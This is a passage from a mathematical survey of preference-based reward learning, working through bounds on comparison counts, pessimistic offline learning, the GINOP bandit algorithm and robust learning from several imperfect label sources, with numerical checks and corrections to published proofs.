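The inequality describes the worst case, so using it carelessly exaggerates how many comparisons a learner needs. After n comparisons, the standard error of an observed share is at most 1/(2√n). Multiplying this by κ, which is about 22,000 when the true reward difference is 10, suggests that the learner needs about 120 million comparisons to reduce the standard error of the reward difference to 1. But at that difference the favourite nearly always wins, so the observed share varies much less. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and under the logistic link p(1 − p) is also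 the slope. The standard error of the reward difference is then roughly √(κ/n), and 22,000 comparisons are enough. A bound that grows with κ² is therefore partly a result of the proof method, but a learner that must measure the largest differences accurately does need a number of comparisons that grows with κ.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study a developer who has only a fixed set of comparisons. They assume a linear reward θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists the known features of prompt x and answer y, and θ holds the unknown weights. The vectors φ(x, y) and θ have lengths at most L and B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. They also require the weights to sum to zero to make θ identifiable.

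This last requirement suits the case where each answer has its own feature, equal to 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The weights are then the rewards themselves, and the requirement is the sum-to-zero anchor. When answers share features, the requirement can rule out the true weights. For example, if the only feature is the number of correct facts, the requirement forces its weight to be zero, even though comparisons would identify the weight. The proof of the main error bound doesn't use the requirement, so the bound holds without it.

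The bound avoids the missing constant by measuring errors in a suitable way. Let zᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in the i-th comparison. For an error v = θ̂ − θ* in the weights, define

‖v‖² = (1/n) · Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)².

This is the average squared error of the predicted reward differences over the pairs that people compared. A change in the weights that raises both rewards in every pair equally has length zero, so it doesn't count as an error. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

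‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features and C is a universal constant. They also add a small multiple of the ordinary squared length to the norm, for datasets in which some directions never vary.

The lemma's statement computes κ from reward differences of at most LB, but its proof uses 2LB. The 2LB bound is correct, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by that much. With LB = 5, the formula in the statement gives κ ≈ 150 instead of about 22,000.

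A small average error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that a four-action problem exists in which the greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest fitted reward, loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size above one.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than C's, and B's is 1 lower than C's. Annotators compare A with C 100 times but B with C only once. If B wins, which happens with probability 0.269, maximum likelihood gives B the highest score the model allows, and the greedy policy picks B even though its reward is 2 lower than A's. The policy's expected loss is at least 0.269 × 2 ≈ 0.54, however many times annotators compare A with C. This mistake barely affects the average error, because B appears in only one of the 101 comparisons.

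The remedy is a pessimistic learner, which scores each policy by its lowest advantage over a fixed reference across all weights that fit the data, then picks the policy with the highest score. With C as the reference, B's single win is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an advantage as low as −2.9. If the 100 comparisons of A with C come out close to their true proportion, they imply an advantage of at least 0.6 for A, so the learner picks A.

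To see why this works in general, let V(π) be the true advantage of policy π over the reference and V̂(π) the pessimistic estimate. The loss of the chosen policy π̂ against the best policy π* is

[V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises V̂. The last bracket is at most zero as long as the true weights are in the confidence set, because V̂ is then never too high. Only the uncertainty about the best policy remains. The data can therefore contain little about bad answers, as long as the data are informative about the best one.

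The data must cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. The final bound multiplies the error bound above by a coverage factor, which is large if the compared pairs carry little information about that difference. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them shows how much the second feature is worth but nothing about the first, which both actions share. The coverage factor can be arbitrarily large if the learner evaluates the first action's reward by itself, but it is at most 1 if the learner first subtracts the other action's features.

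An answer can therefore appear in the data very often and still lack coverage. Suppose annotators compare A with B a million times and C with D a million times, and the four answers share no features. If the reference is B and the best answer is C, the guarantee is vacuous because no chain of comparisons connects B and C.

Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. Their remark that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the resulting policy holds for a greedy policy but not for a pessimistic one. Suppose A's estimated advantage over C is 0.3, give or take 0.5. With C as the reference, A's lowest advantage is −0.2 and C's is 0, so a pessimistic learner picks C. With A as the reference, C's lowest advantage is −0.8 and A's is 0, so it picks A. When the data are inconclusive, a pessimistic learner tends to stay with its reference, so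 developers should choose a reference they would be content to deploy.

The guarantee for pessimism is close to the best possible. For problems with coverage factor Λ, Zhu and colleagues show that every method has a worst-case loss of at least order Λ√(d/n), which matches their bound for pessimism if one treats κ as a constant. They also simulated the example they had built to make the greedy policy fail, using 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the error in the weights, measured in the norm above, fell and the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, but the greedy policy did not improve.

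Neural reward models are harder to analyse. When the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, the error bound contains a term that does not vanish however many comparisons there are. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a rationale for using the divergence penalty with such models, though they don't prove a guarantee for it. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, and so near the answers that the data cover.

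### Reward labels for ordinary algorithms

A developer who can still ask for comparisons can choose the most useful ones to request. Wang and colleagues put a small program, the Preference-to-Reward interface, between the annotators and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm generates trajectories and needs a reward for each one, which the interface supplies in four steps.

1. Before training starts, it runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory, τ₀. Its confidence set initially contains every candidate reward function.
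2. When the algorithm requests a reward for τ, the interface computes R(τ) − R(τ₀) for all the functions in the set. If the results agree to within 2ε₀, it returns one of them without asking anybody.
3. If they disagree, annotators compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface returns the difference x whose predicted probability σ(x) is closest to the share of comparisons that τ won.
4. It then removes from the set the functions that fit the labels collected so far too poorly.

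If τ wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, its label is 1. Apart from estimation error, every label equals the true reward minus R(τ₀), so all rewards shift by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The interface can also work with comparisons of single steps. A constant is then subtracted at every step, but the ranking still doesn't change because all episodes have the same number of steps, H.

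The labels contain small errors, so the algorithm on the receiving end has to tolerate them. Suppose it still finds a policy within ε of the best when each label is off by up to g(ε). Wang and colleagues prove that it then needs no more episodes with the interface than with true rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most of order

d̄² · κ² / g(ε)²,

where d̄ is the eluder dimension of a class of reward functions described below. They write α for the lowest slope, so 1/α² in their theorem is κ² here. For a task with S states and A actions, one standard algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² comparisons.

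With this interface, the number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many episodes the algorithm runs. Asking annotators about every trajectory would increase their workload with each episode and delay training until they answered. Another alternative is to learn the whole reward function before training, but without a good dataset to start from, this requires exploring the environment thoroughly, which is at least as hard as the original task.

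The missing constant enters the bound through d̄. To allow for it, Wang and colleagues enlarge the class of candidates by adding R + c for every candidate R and every c between −H and 0. For linear rewards, this only raises the number of features from d to d + 1, because the constant acts as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. For a general class of eluder dimension d, their bound on d̄ is of order H·d^1.5/ε₀. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, this is about 3,200, and the query bound contains d̄². The actual effect of enlarging the class may be much smaller, because the interface uses only the functions R(τ) − R(τ₀), a small part of the enlarged class.

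The slope constant κ is the bigger problem. Wang and colleagues set m, the number of times annotators compare the same pair, on the order of d̄κ²/ε₀², ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with d̄ = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, this is about 90,000 when κ = 9.5 and about 500 billion when κ = 22,000. The proof also needs the repeated judgements to be independent. Wang and colleagues, discussing rankings of several items, call it improbable that one person would judge copies of the same two items independently, and the same doubt applies here.

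Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of τ₀. A random policy usually performs badly, so good trajectories beat τ₀ almost every time, and the link is flat at such large reward differences. Suppose τ₀ has reward 0 and two good trajectories have rewards 9 and 10. Measuring the difference between the two good trajectories with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 direct comparisons. If annotators may compare them only with τ₀, it takes about 120,000 comparisons for each trajectory.

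Wang and colleagues also change one algorithm itself instead of feeding it labels. The adapted algorithm, P-OMLE, fits rewards to the comparisons by likelihood. In each round it picks the policy, reward and environment model that maximise J(π) − R(τ₀), where J(π) is the policy's value. Subtracting R(τ₀) cancels every shift, so adding a constant to all rewards can't make a policy look promising. In the settings they analyse, the number of comparisons grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the reward class, rather than cubically as with the interface, but that number also depends on how hard the environment is to learn. P-OMLE still compares every new trajectory with a fixed one, and κ² stays in its bound. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case.

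### Choosing both options together

A learner can stay on the steep part of the link by comparing good options with each other. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, develop this idea for a simpler problem without states or trajectories. In each round the learner picks two options, x and x', and sees which one wins under the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss in the round is the average shortfall of the two against the best option x*:

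ρ = R(x*) − [R(x) + R(x')]/2.

The GINOP algorithm works with the class of difference functions R(x) − R(x'), in which rewards that differ only by a constant become the same function. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate whose negative log-likelihood, or log-loss, is within a set amount of the best fit's. Log-loss works better than squared error here because it accounts for the lower noise in comparisons where one option is much more likely to win.

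For any pair, let ω(x, x') be the gap between the largest and the smallest reward difference that the remaining candidates predict. GINOP plays the pair with the highest score

R̂(x) + R̂(x') + ω(x, x'),

where R̂ is the fitted reward. Two copies of the same option have ω = 0, so the bonus favours pairs of different options about which the candidates disagree. A constant added to R̂ raises every pair's score by twice that constant and has no effect on the choice.

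This rule solves the problem of the optimistic learner that kept playing A because it could explain away the promise of B with a constant. The learner knew that A was 0.5 better than C, and that B was between 0 and 1 better than C. Suppose R̂ is 0 for C and 0.5 for both A and B. The pair A and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, where the 1 is there because their difference could lie between −0.5 and 0.5. B and C score 1.5, two copies of A score 1, and A and C score 0.5. GINOP picks the highest-scoring pair, A and B, which is the comparison the learner needs.

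The choice rule also guarantees that the loss in a round is at most ω for the pair played. Twice the loss is the sum of the best option's leads over x and over x'. As long as the true reward is among the candidates, each lead exceeds its fitted value by at most the corresponding width, so

2ρ ≤ [R̂(x*) − R̂(x)] + ω(x*, x) + [R̂(x*) − R̂(x')] + ω(x*, x').

GINOP chose the pair (x, x') over (x*, x'), so R̂(x*) − R̂(x) ≤ ω(x, x') − ω(x*, x'). It also chose (x, x') over (x, x*), so R̂(x*) − R̂(x') ≤ ω(x, x') − ω(x*, x). Substituting these bounds cancels the widths that involve x* and leaves 2ρ ≤ 2ω(x, x'). The argument for optimism therefore works with only differences, without an anchor.

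### Keeping κ out of the main term

We still need to show that the widths shrink, and for this we use the eluder dimension. Applying its original definition to comparison probabilities would bring κ back. Suppose that on every pair so far, one candidate reward predicts a difference of 9 and another predicts 10, so their probabilities differ by only 0.00008. On the next pair, they may predict differences of 0 and 1, which makes their probabilities differ by 0.231. It would take nearly nine million of the earlier pairs for the squared gaps in probability to add up to the squared gap on this one. A close fit to past probabilities therefore does little to rule out large gaps in probability on a new pair.

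Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound by Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025) showing that the eluder dimension of the whole class of generalised linear models, which pass a linear score through a link function, must grow with κ. So a flat link remains a problem even when learners put their confidence sets on the comparison probabilities, as Chen and colleagues do. When those probabilities come from a linear reward, the dependence on κ moves from the conversion inequality into the eluder dimension.

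Bakhtiari and colleagues tried to avoid it by measuring the dimension only among functions close to the truth. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this requires the estimate to be accurate for every option, including those the learner doesn't play. They add that the number of rounds in which the estimate is inaccurate for at least one option can grow as fast as the total number of rounds.

GINOP's analysis changes the definition of a surprise instead. A new pair is a surprise if some candidate has total excess log-loss of at most ε² on past pairs, but its squared error in the reward difference on the new pair, multiplied by the slope there, exceeds ε². Flat stretches of the link shrink both quantities in about the same proportion, so the ratio between steep and flat slopes cancels. For linear rewards, the resulting dimension d_σ is proportional to the number of features d, up to a logarithmic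 factor. It still grows with the range of the rewards, but roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

This definition controls the sum of √slope · ω over the pairs played, while the regret bound needs the sum of ω itself. Dividing by the smallest slope would reintroduce κ. But if two options lie on a flat part of the link, their rewards are far apart, so at least one of them must be poor and the learner must be losing a lot in that round. The best option compared with itself has a slope of exactly ¼. For any other pair, the two rewards differ by at most 2ρ, and the slope of the logistic function changes at a rate of at most ¼, so

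¼ ≤ slope + ρ/2.

Substituting this into the sum gives an inequality of the form Regret ≤ a + b·√Regret. Here a comes from the slope-weighted widths and is free of κ, while b² contains the sum of the squared widths and is proportional to κ. Solving for the regret gives at most 2a + 2b². Up to constants and logarithms, the result over T rounds is

Regret ≤ √(T · d_σ · log N) + κ · d_σ² · log N,

where N is the number of functions it takes to approximate the whole class closely. For linear rewards this becomes d√T + κd³. Earlier methods for linear rewards have bounds of order κd√T, in which the slope constant multiplies the part that grows with T.

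Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. This is right about long-run growth, since d√T matches both the bound for observed rewards and a known lower limit for comparisons, but it can take a very long time to apply. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the term κd³ is 22 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d√T overtakes it only after about 5 trillion rounds. A learner that can lose at most 10 per round can lose at most 20 million in its first two million rounds, so the bound gives no information over that stretch. GINOP may well do better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show this.

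Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP for 2,000 rounds with 30 options and averaged the results over 20 trials. They used three kinds of reward: a linear function with 10 to 20 features, a bumpy test function with many local peaks, and a cosine of a linear score. On the linear rewards, GINOP had lower total regret than all three other methods. On the cosine, it had lower regret than both methods based on neural networks. On the bumpy function, it had lower regret than two of the three methods and performed about as well as the third, MR-LPF, which already avoids κ by working in phases.

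The linear rewards lay between −2 and 2, so κ was at most 57. The bumpy function is a harder test because, by its printed formula, the rewards of the 30 options differ by up to about 12, which puts κ in the hundreds of thousands. GINOP's result on this function suggests that a large κ need not hurt its performance in practice. However, the simulated annotators in all these experiments followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the theory assumes. The theorem covers very general reward functions, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient implementation for such classes to future work.

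### When the best answer is clearly better

These bounds depend on measuring reward differences accurately, but a learner that only has to pick the best of several answers needs only the signs of those differences. If two answers differ by 10, twenty comparisons will almost certainly all go the same way. From twenty wins in a row, the learner can conclude at 95% confidence that the difference is at least 1.8. It can't tell whether the difference is 5 or 10, but it would pick the same answer either way.

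A margin condition tightens the regret bound by limiting the share of prompts on which the best answer has only a small lead over the next best. If a fitted reward model gets every reward difference right to within ε, it can rank another answer above the best one only when the true gap between them is at most ε. Choosing the model's top-ranked answer therefore loses at most ε on any prompt, and nothing on prompts where the best answer leads by more than ε. If the share of prompts with a lead of at most ε is no more than M·εᵃ, for some constants M and a, the average loss is at most M·ε^(1+a). With M = a = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.01, compared with 0.1 without the margin condition.

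The argument depends only on the size of the errors, not on the form of the reward, so it applies to neural reward models as well as linear ones. It does require a bound on those errors, which is hard to obtain for neural networks. For data collection, the argument suggests that the best answer is easy to learn on prompts where annotators clearly agree about it, even when the exact rewards remain uncertain.

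This shortcut does not work for gambles or under the divergence penalty. The size of the differences matters in both cases, so the learner may need more comparisons where the link is flat.

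## Taking the comparison probability as the thing to learn

Shi and colleagues respond to the missing constant by changing what the theory makes promises about. Comparisons never reveal the level of the reward, but they do reveal the comparison probability

q_R(τ, τ') = σ(R(τ) − R(τ')).

The algorithm still fits a reward, because a reward is a convenient way to generate comparison probabilities for unlabelled pairs. But the confidence set, the exploration bonus and the regret are all defined in terms of q_R, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change them.

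Shi and colleagues argue that, because the constant is missing, "the analysis cannot be carried out directly in reward space". Methods that use reward differences already cast doubt on this claim. A better reason to work with probabilities is that, in the problem they study, the labels come from several sources and none is fully reliable.

### Several imperfect sources and one reference policy

In each of K episodes, the learner chooses a policy πₖ and runs it once to get a trajectory τₖ. It also runs a fixed reference policy π₀, such as a pretrained model or an approved controller, to get a second trajectory τₖ,₀. An ideal annotator would prefer τₖ with probability p*ₖ = q_R*(τₖ, τₖ,₀), where R* is the true reward. R* need not be a sum of per-step rewards. The link function is known, never decreases and has a bounded slope.

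The learner never hears from the ideal annotator. Instead, M sources label each pair, and they may be crowdworkers, experts or other AI models. Source m behaves as if it had its own reward Rᵐ, so it prefers τₖ with some other probability pᵐₖ. Given the pair, the labels are independent. The only limit on the sources' errors is a budget ω:

Σₖ |pᵐₖ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω for every source m,

whatever policies the learner plays.

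With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, a source may be off by 0.005 per episode on average. Such errors can be pictured as flipped labels. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 takes one flip in ten comparisons on average, so a total deviation of 50 corresponds to only about 50 flipped labels out of 10,000. A source that differs from the ideal annotator by 0.05 in every episode has a total deviation of 500, ten times the limit.

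The budget is stricter still for a source whose reward never changes. It has to hold even if the same pair comes up in every episode, so the source's error can't exceed ω/K, or 0.005, on any pair that could keep coming up. A source whose standards vary over time can concentrate its errors. For example, it might label 100 episodes at random, with an error of up to 0.5 in each, and the other 9,900 perfectly. The formula for pᵐₖ gives each source a single fixed reward, but the counterexample discussed below requires sources whose rewards change.

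Shi and colleagues measure performance by L(π), the probability that a trajectory from π beats one from the reference policy, averaged over trajectories from both policies. Their regret is therefore measured in win probability, which may not rank policies in the same order as reward does.

### Averaging labels

Working with probabilities makes it simple to combine labels from M sources. If the sources are ideal, the share that prefer τₖ, written f̄ₖ, is an unbiased estimate of p*ₖ with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√M). This bound is 0.25 for four sources and 0.5 for one.

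Converting each share into a reward difference first would not work, because the log-odds of a share of 1 are infinite. Suppose the true difference is 1, so each of four ideal sources prefers τₖ with probability 0.731. All four then prefer τₖ with probability 0.731⁴ ≈ 0.29. If the true difference is 2, they all prefer it in 60% of episodes. A single unanimous episode makes the average log-odds infinite or undefined, but the average of the shares over many episodes with the same true difference still approaches the right probability.

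Probabilities are also a natural unit for measuring mistakes. A deviation of 0.005 changes the log-odds by 0.02 if the true probability is 0.5, but by 0.7 if it is 0.99. With an error budget in units of reward, the same few wrong labels would therefore count as trivial on one pair and serious on another.

The averaged label also stays within the budget, because the size of the average deviation is never larger than the average size of the deviations. If three sources are perfect and the fourth has a total deviation of 200, the averaged label has a total deviation of at most 50. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but a bias that all the sources share remains in full. The reduction in noise also depends on the independence assumption, since four copies of one model's label are as noisy as one label.

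Least squares needs only the average. For a predicted probability q and labels f¹ to fᴹ,

Σₘ (q − fᵐ)² = M(q − f̄)² + Σₘ (f̄ − fᵐ)²,

and the last sum does not depend on q. For example, with labels 1, 1, 1 and 0 and a prediction of 0.6, the left side is 0.84 and the right side is 0.09 + 0.75.

None of this requires giving up the reward. The log-likelihood of M labels is M[f̄ log q + (1 − f̄) log(1 − q)], which also depends on the labels only through their average. Maximum likelihood fits one reward to all the pairs together and never computes the log-odds of a single episode. The infinite values are a problem only for methods that convert each pair into a reward difference separately.

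### The algorithm

The algorithm, RL-MSIP, begins each episode by fitting a reward R̂ to the past comparisons by weighted least squares. It minimises

Σₜ wₜ Σₘ (q_R(τₜ, τₜ,₀) − fᵐₜ)²,

where wₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 for episode t. The confidence set then contains every comparison function q_R whose weighted squared distance from q_R̂, summed over the past pairs, is at most a chosen radius β. For any pair of trajectories, the exploration bonus is based on how far a function in the set can exceed q_R̂ on that pair.

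The learner also has to estimate how the environment responds to its actions. It fits a model that predicts the average of selected value functions over the next state, rather than the probability of every possible next state, because planning depends only on such averages. The labels don't corrupt these observations, but they influence which policies the learner runs and so which states it sees. Shi and colleagues therefore weight the observations in this step as well.

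Next, the learner scores each whole policy by adding its estimated win probability against the reference policy to its average bonuses for uncertainty about comparisons and about the environment. Suppose one policy has an estimated win probability of 0.60 and bonuses totalling 0.02, and another has 0.55 and 0.10. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.65, so the learner runs the second. The fixed reference policy makes this choice simpler than in the method of Chen and colleagues, who keep a set of near-optimal policies and must select two to compare.

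Finally, the algorithm thins its data by keeping each past sample with a probability that rises with the sample's influence on the fit. A sample kept with probability 0.1 counts ten times. Thinning limits how complicated the bonus can become, which is required for the proof for general function classes. It also adds an error of order HKε to the regret, where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the accuracy of the thinning. To keep this error near √K, ε has to be about 1/(H√K). With d features, the samples' influences add up to about d, so the average influence is d/K. The algorithm divides influence by ε² to set the probability of keeping a sample, which gives about dH² on average. Since this is above 1, the algorithm will typically keep nearly all its data.

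### Less weight where the learner knows less

The weights come from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). A contextual bandit is a learning problem with one-step episodes. In each round, the learner sees a set of options, picks one and observes a noisy reward for it. In the linear case, the reward of an option with features x is θ·x. An adversary adds an error c to each observed reward, and the sizes of these errors total at most C.

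A wrong label does the most damage where the learner has little other information. If an option has only two observations, one wrong label accounts for half the evidence about it. After 1,000 observations it accounts for a thousandth. He and colleagues measure what the learner doesn't know about an option by u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where the matrix Σ adds up the weighted features of past choices. They give the new observation the weight

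w = min(1, α/u).

An error c can then shift the estimate by at most |c|·w·u, which is at most α|c|. All the errors together can therefore shift it by at most αC. Random noise shifts it by about √d, where d is the number of features, so setting α = √d/C keeps the effect of the errors as small as that of the noise. Without the weights, the standard argument only limits the shift to order C, and the regret bound contains C√K.

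This protection slows learning about unfamiliar options. With a single feature that always equals 1, C = 50 and Σ starting at 1, the first observation gets a weight of 0.02, and observations count in full only after about 4,900 rounds. In general, the total uncertainty over the rounds with reduced weight is d/α. Multiplying by the size of the estimation error, about √d, gives dC. The full regret bound is d√K + dC up to logarithms, so C adds a separate term instead of multiplying √K.

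Shi and colleagues replace u with the largest disagreement among candidate functions on the new pair, relative to their disagreement on past pairs. They call the resulting weights "imperfection-adaptive", but the learner does not detect bad labels. The weight depends on the pair and the past data, and is the same for all M sources in an episode. If three sources are perfect and the fourth has a total deviation of 200, the algorithm still averages all four. Ignoring constants and dimension, its bound is √(10,000/4) + 50 = 100, while a learner that used only the three perfect sources would have a bound of √(10,000/3) ≈ 58.

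### From the confidence set to regret

The proof follows the optimism argument for observed rewards, with comparison functions in place of rewards. The loss in an episode is at most about twice the width of the confidence set at the pairs the learner expects to see, plus a term for uncertainty about the environment. The eluder dimension of the class of comparison functions limits how often the width can be large.

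In reward space, the constant enters at the last step, where shifted candidates such as R and R + 9 keep the width from shrinking. Both give the same comparison probabilities, so here they count as one function and the shift adds nothing to the width. Nor does it change a policy's optimistic score, because that score is a win probability.

The printed proof has two gaps. The first is in the bonus, which multiplies the excess over q_R̂ by a factor of at most ½. If the true probability can be up to 0.4 above the estimate, the bonus is at most 0.2, so the optimistic score can be lower than the true value. The next step of the proof assumes this can't happen. Removing the factor fixes the gap.

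The second gap concerns ω. The radius β in the proof contains a term of at least order ω. By the usual argument, the widths add up to about √(βdK), so this term contributes roughly √(ωK), which is 707 for K = 10,000 and ω = 50. The lemma that adds up the bonuses has ω instead, which is 50, and cites earlier robustness arguments for the difference. The proof is missing a threshold for reducing weights that gets stricter as the budget grows, like the α = √d/C used by He and colleagues. Such a threshold keeps the errors from enlarging the radius.

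For one-step episodes with a linear link, their theorem gives the claimed result directly. An averaged label is an observation with noise of scale 1/(2√M) and total error at most ω, and substituting these values gives a regret of order d√(K/M) + dω. For general comparison functions and longer episodes, the result depends on a version of this argument that Shi and colleagues cite but don't work out.

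### The bounds in numbers

When the learner knows how the environment behaves, the upper bound for linear rewards is, up to logarithms,

Regret ≤ d√(K/M) + dω.

The linear version replaces the eluder dimension with d, which leaves out its dependence on the slope constant κ. If we ignore constants and dimension, the total for K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50 is 50 + 50 = 100, or an average loss of 0.01 in win probability per episode.

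The two terms are equal when M = K/ω², which is four sources in this example. Adding more sources helps little after that, since the bound is still 60 with 100 sources and never falls below 50. If each source were off by 0.05 in every episode, ω would be 500, and the bound would be at least 500 however many sources there were. A developer in that position would gain more from giving annotators better instructions than from adding annotators.

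Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of max(√(K/M), ω). The proof for the √(K/M) term assumes perfect labels. It considers a case where one of several actions beats the reference slightly more than half the time, and the others beat it exactly half the time. If the advantage is of order 1/√(KM), KM labels are barely enough to find the better action, and missing it for most of the K episodes results in regret of about √(K/M).

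For the second part, one action beats the reference with probability 0.505 and the other with probability 0.5, but every source labels by a fair coin flip. The sources are off by 0.005 whenever the learner plays the better action, so their total deviation is at most 50 over 10,000 episodes. The labels don't depend on which action is better, so if each action is equally likely to be the better one, the learner picks the wrong one half the time on average and loses 0.005 × 5,000 = 25. This argument works for any algorithm and needs only sources with fixed rewards.

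If the learner also has to learn how the environment behaves, the bound gains a term √(H²d_P³K), where d_P is the number of features in the model of the environment. With H = 10 and d_P = 10, this term is about 31,600 for K = 10,000, although regret can't exceed 10,000. It falls below K only after 100,000 episodes. More sources don't reduce it, because they all label the same trajectory and provide no further observations of the environment. The rate √(K/M) + ω in the paper's abstract therefore applies to a known environment. This includes the case of a chatbot that gives a single answer, since it has no later states to predict.

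The learner also needs ω, or at least an upper limit on it, to set its weights and confidence set. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, this protects the learner up to a budget of 50. If the true budget is 60, the only remaining guarantee is that regret is at most K. A more cautious default would cover larger budgets but increase regret even if all the labels were perfect. He and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in the linear bandit. If an algorithm's regret is at most R_K with perfect feedback, errors that add up to about R_K/d can make its regret grow in proportion to K.

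### What happens without the weights

To show that the weights are necessary, Shi and colleagues consider a simpler learner that averages all the labels, fits them by ordinary least squares and makes its confidence set just wide enough to account for random noise. They state that this learner's regret is at least of order min(ω√K, K) on some problem. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, this is 5,000, compared with about 100 for the weighted algorithm.

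Their proof reduces the problem to a linear bandit by using one-step episodes and a link function that is linear near zero. They then cite earlier work, including He and colleagues, for the claim that the unweighted learner loses this much. But He and colleagues derive the C√K term as an upper bound, so the standard analysis allows a loss this large but doesn't show that it occurs.

Other results do support the warning. The trade-off theorem of He and colleagues applies to the unweighted learner, whose regret with perfect labels is about d√(K/M). Errors that add up to about √(K/M) can make its regret proportional to K. In the example this threshold is 50, the same as the budget, so losses in the thousands are plausible, up to constants. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) describes an even stronger attack from a 2020 paper. A malicious agent could make a linear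 contextual bandit algorithm take any action the agent chose in nearly every round, while the total corruption of the rewards grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

These attacks depend on errors that respond to the learner's choices or come in bursts. Sources with fixed rewards are much less dangerous. As explained above, such a source can be off by at most ω/K on any pair that could keep coming up. In the linear bandit, errors cₖ of this size shift the unweighted estimate by at most

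√(Σₖ cₖ²) ≤ ω/√K,

which is 0.5 in the example, while the general argument allows a shift of order 50. A learner that widens its confidence set by 0.5 then has an additional regret of order √d·ω, with no weights at all. He and colleagues discuss this case under the name of misspecification, and they note that the bound for their weighted algorithm is worse than the best known one by a factor of √d.

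Shi and colleagues motivate their work with "systematic, persistent mismatches" between sources, such as differences in taste or expertise. A slightly wider confidence set is enough to handle these mismatches, at least in the linear case. The weights are useful against manipulation, or against sources that are usually reliable but occasionally fail badly.

### Two corrections to the linear case

The linear version of the theory contains a formula that conflicts with the paper's starting point. Shi and colleagues assume a reward θ·φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists the features of a trajectory, but then write the comparison probability as σ(θ·φ(τ)), which leaves out the second trajectory. If two trajectories both have reward 1, each would beat the other with probability 0.731. Adding 1 to every reward would raise this to 0.881, so the formula isn't shift-invariant either.

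The correct formula is σ(θ·[φ(τ) − φ(τ')]), which gives 0.5 for two equal trajectories. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) uses this form. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and observes which one wins. The paper treats the difference between their feature vectors as a single input to a logistic model. The correction keeps the number of features the same and at most doubles the norm of the feature vector, so the growth rates in the theorems don't change. The printed formula is correct only if the reference trajectory always has reward zero, which amounts to an anchor.

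The other correction is that squared error is generally not convex if the predictions pass through a logistic link. Shi and colleagues state that in the linear setting the optimisation problems are convex and have efficient solutions. A convex function has no local minimum worse than its global minimum, so a search that moves steadily downhill finds the best fit. Suppose the label is 0 and the predicted reward difference is x, so that the squared error is σ(x)². The error is 0.776 at x = 2 and 0.995 at x = 6, with an average of 0.885. At the midpoint, x = 4, it is 0.964, whereas a convex function's value there couldn't exceed the average. The second derivative is negative wherever σ(x) > 2/3, which is where the model is fairly confident and wrong.

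There the squared error is also nearly flat. At x = 6 its slope is only 0.005, so an algorithm that follows the slope hardly moves, while the slope of the log-loss is 0.998. The log-loss is also convex for a linear reward with a logistic link, so it is easier to fit. Squared error has an advantage when labels are unreliable, because a single label can add at most 1 to it (before weighting), while a wrong label at x = 6 adds 6 to the log-loss.

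Choosing the policy is probably the harder problem. Neither the probability of beating the reference nor the bonus is a sum of rewards for individual steps, so the learner can't use the standard method of planning backwards one step at a time over the environment's states. The theorems assume that the learner finds the best policy exactly.

### Robust learning with reward differences

The claim that the analysis must leave reward space fails even for unreliable labels. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary flip up to C labels after seeing the pair and the true preference. Their algorithm fits a linear reward by weighted maximum likelihood, with weights of the same kind as those of He and colleagues. The weighted fit solves

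λθ + Σᵢ wᵢ (σ(θ·zᵢ) − oᵢ) zᵢ = 0,

where zᵢ is the difference between the two options' features, oᵢ is the observed label, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the weights θ finite. The reward enters only through differences, so the constant cancels. Apart from a factor for the slope of the link, the regret in reward is of order d√T + dC over T rounds, and Di and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.

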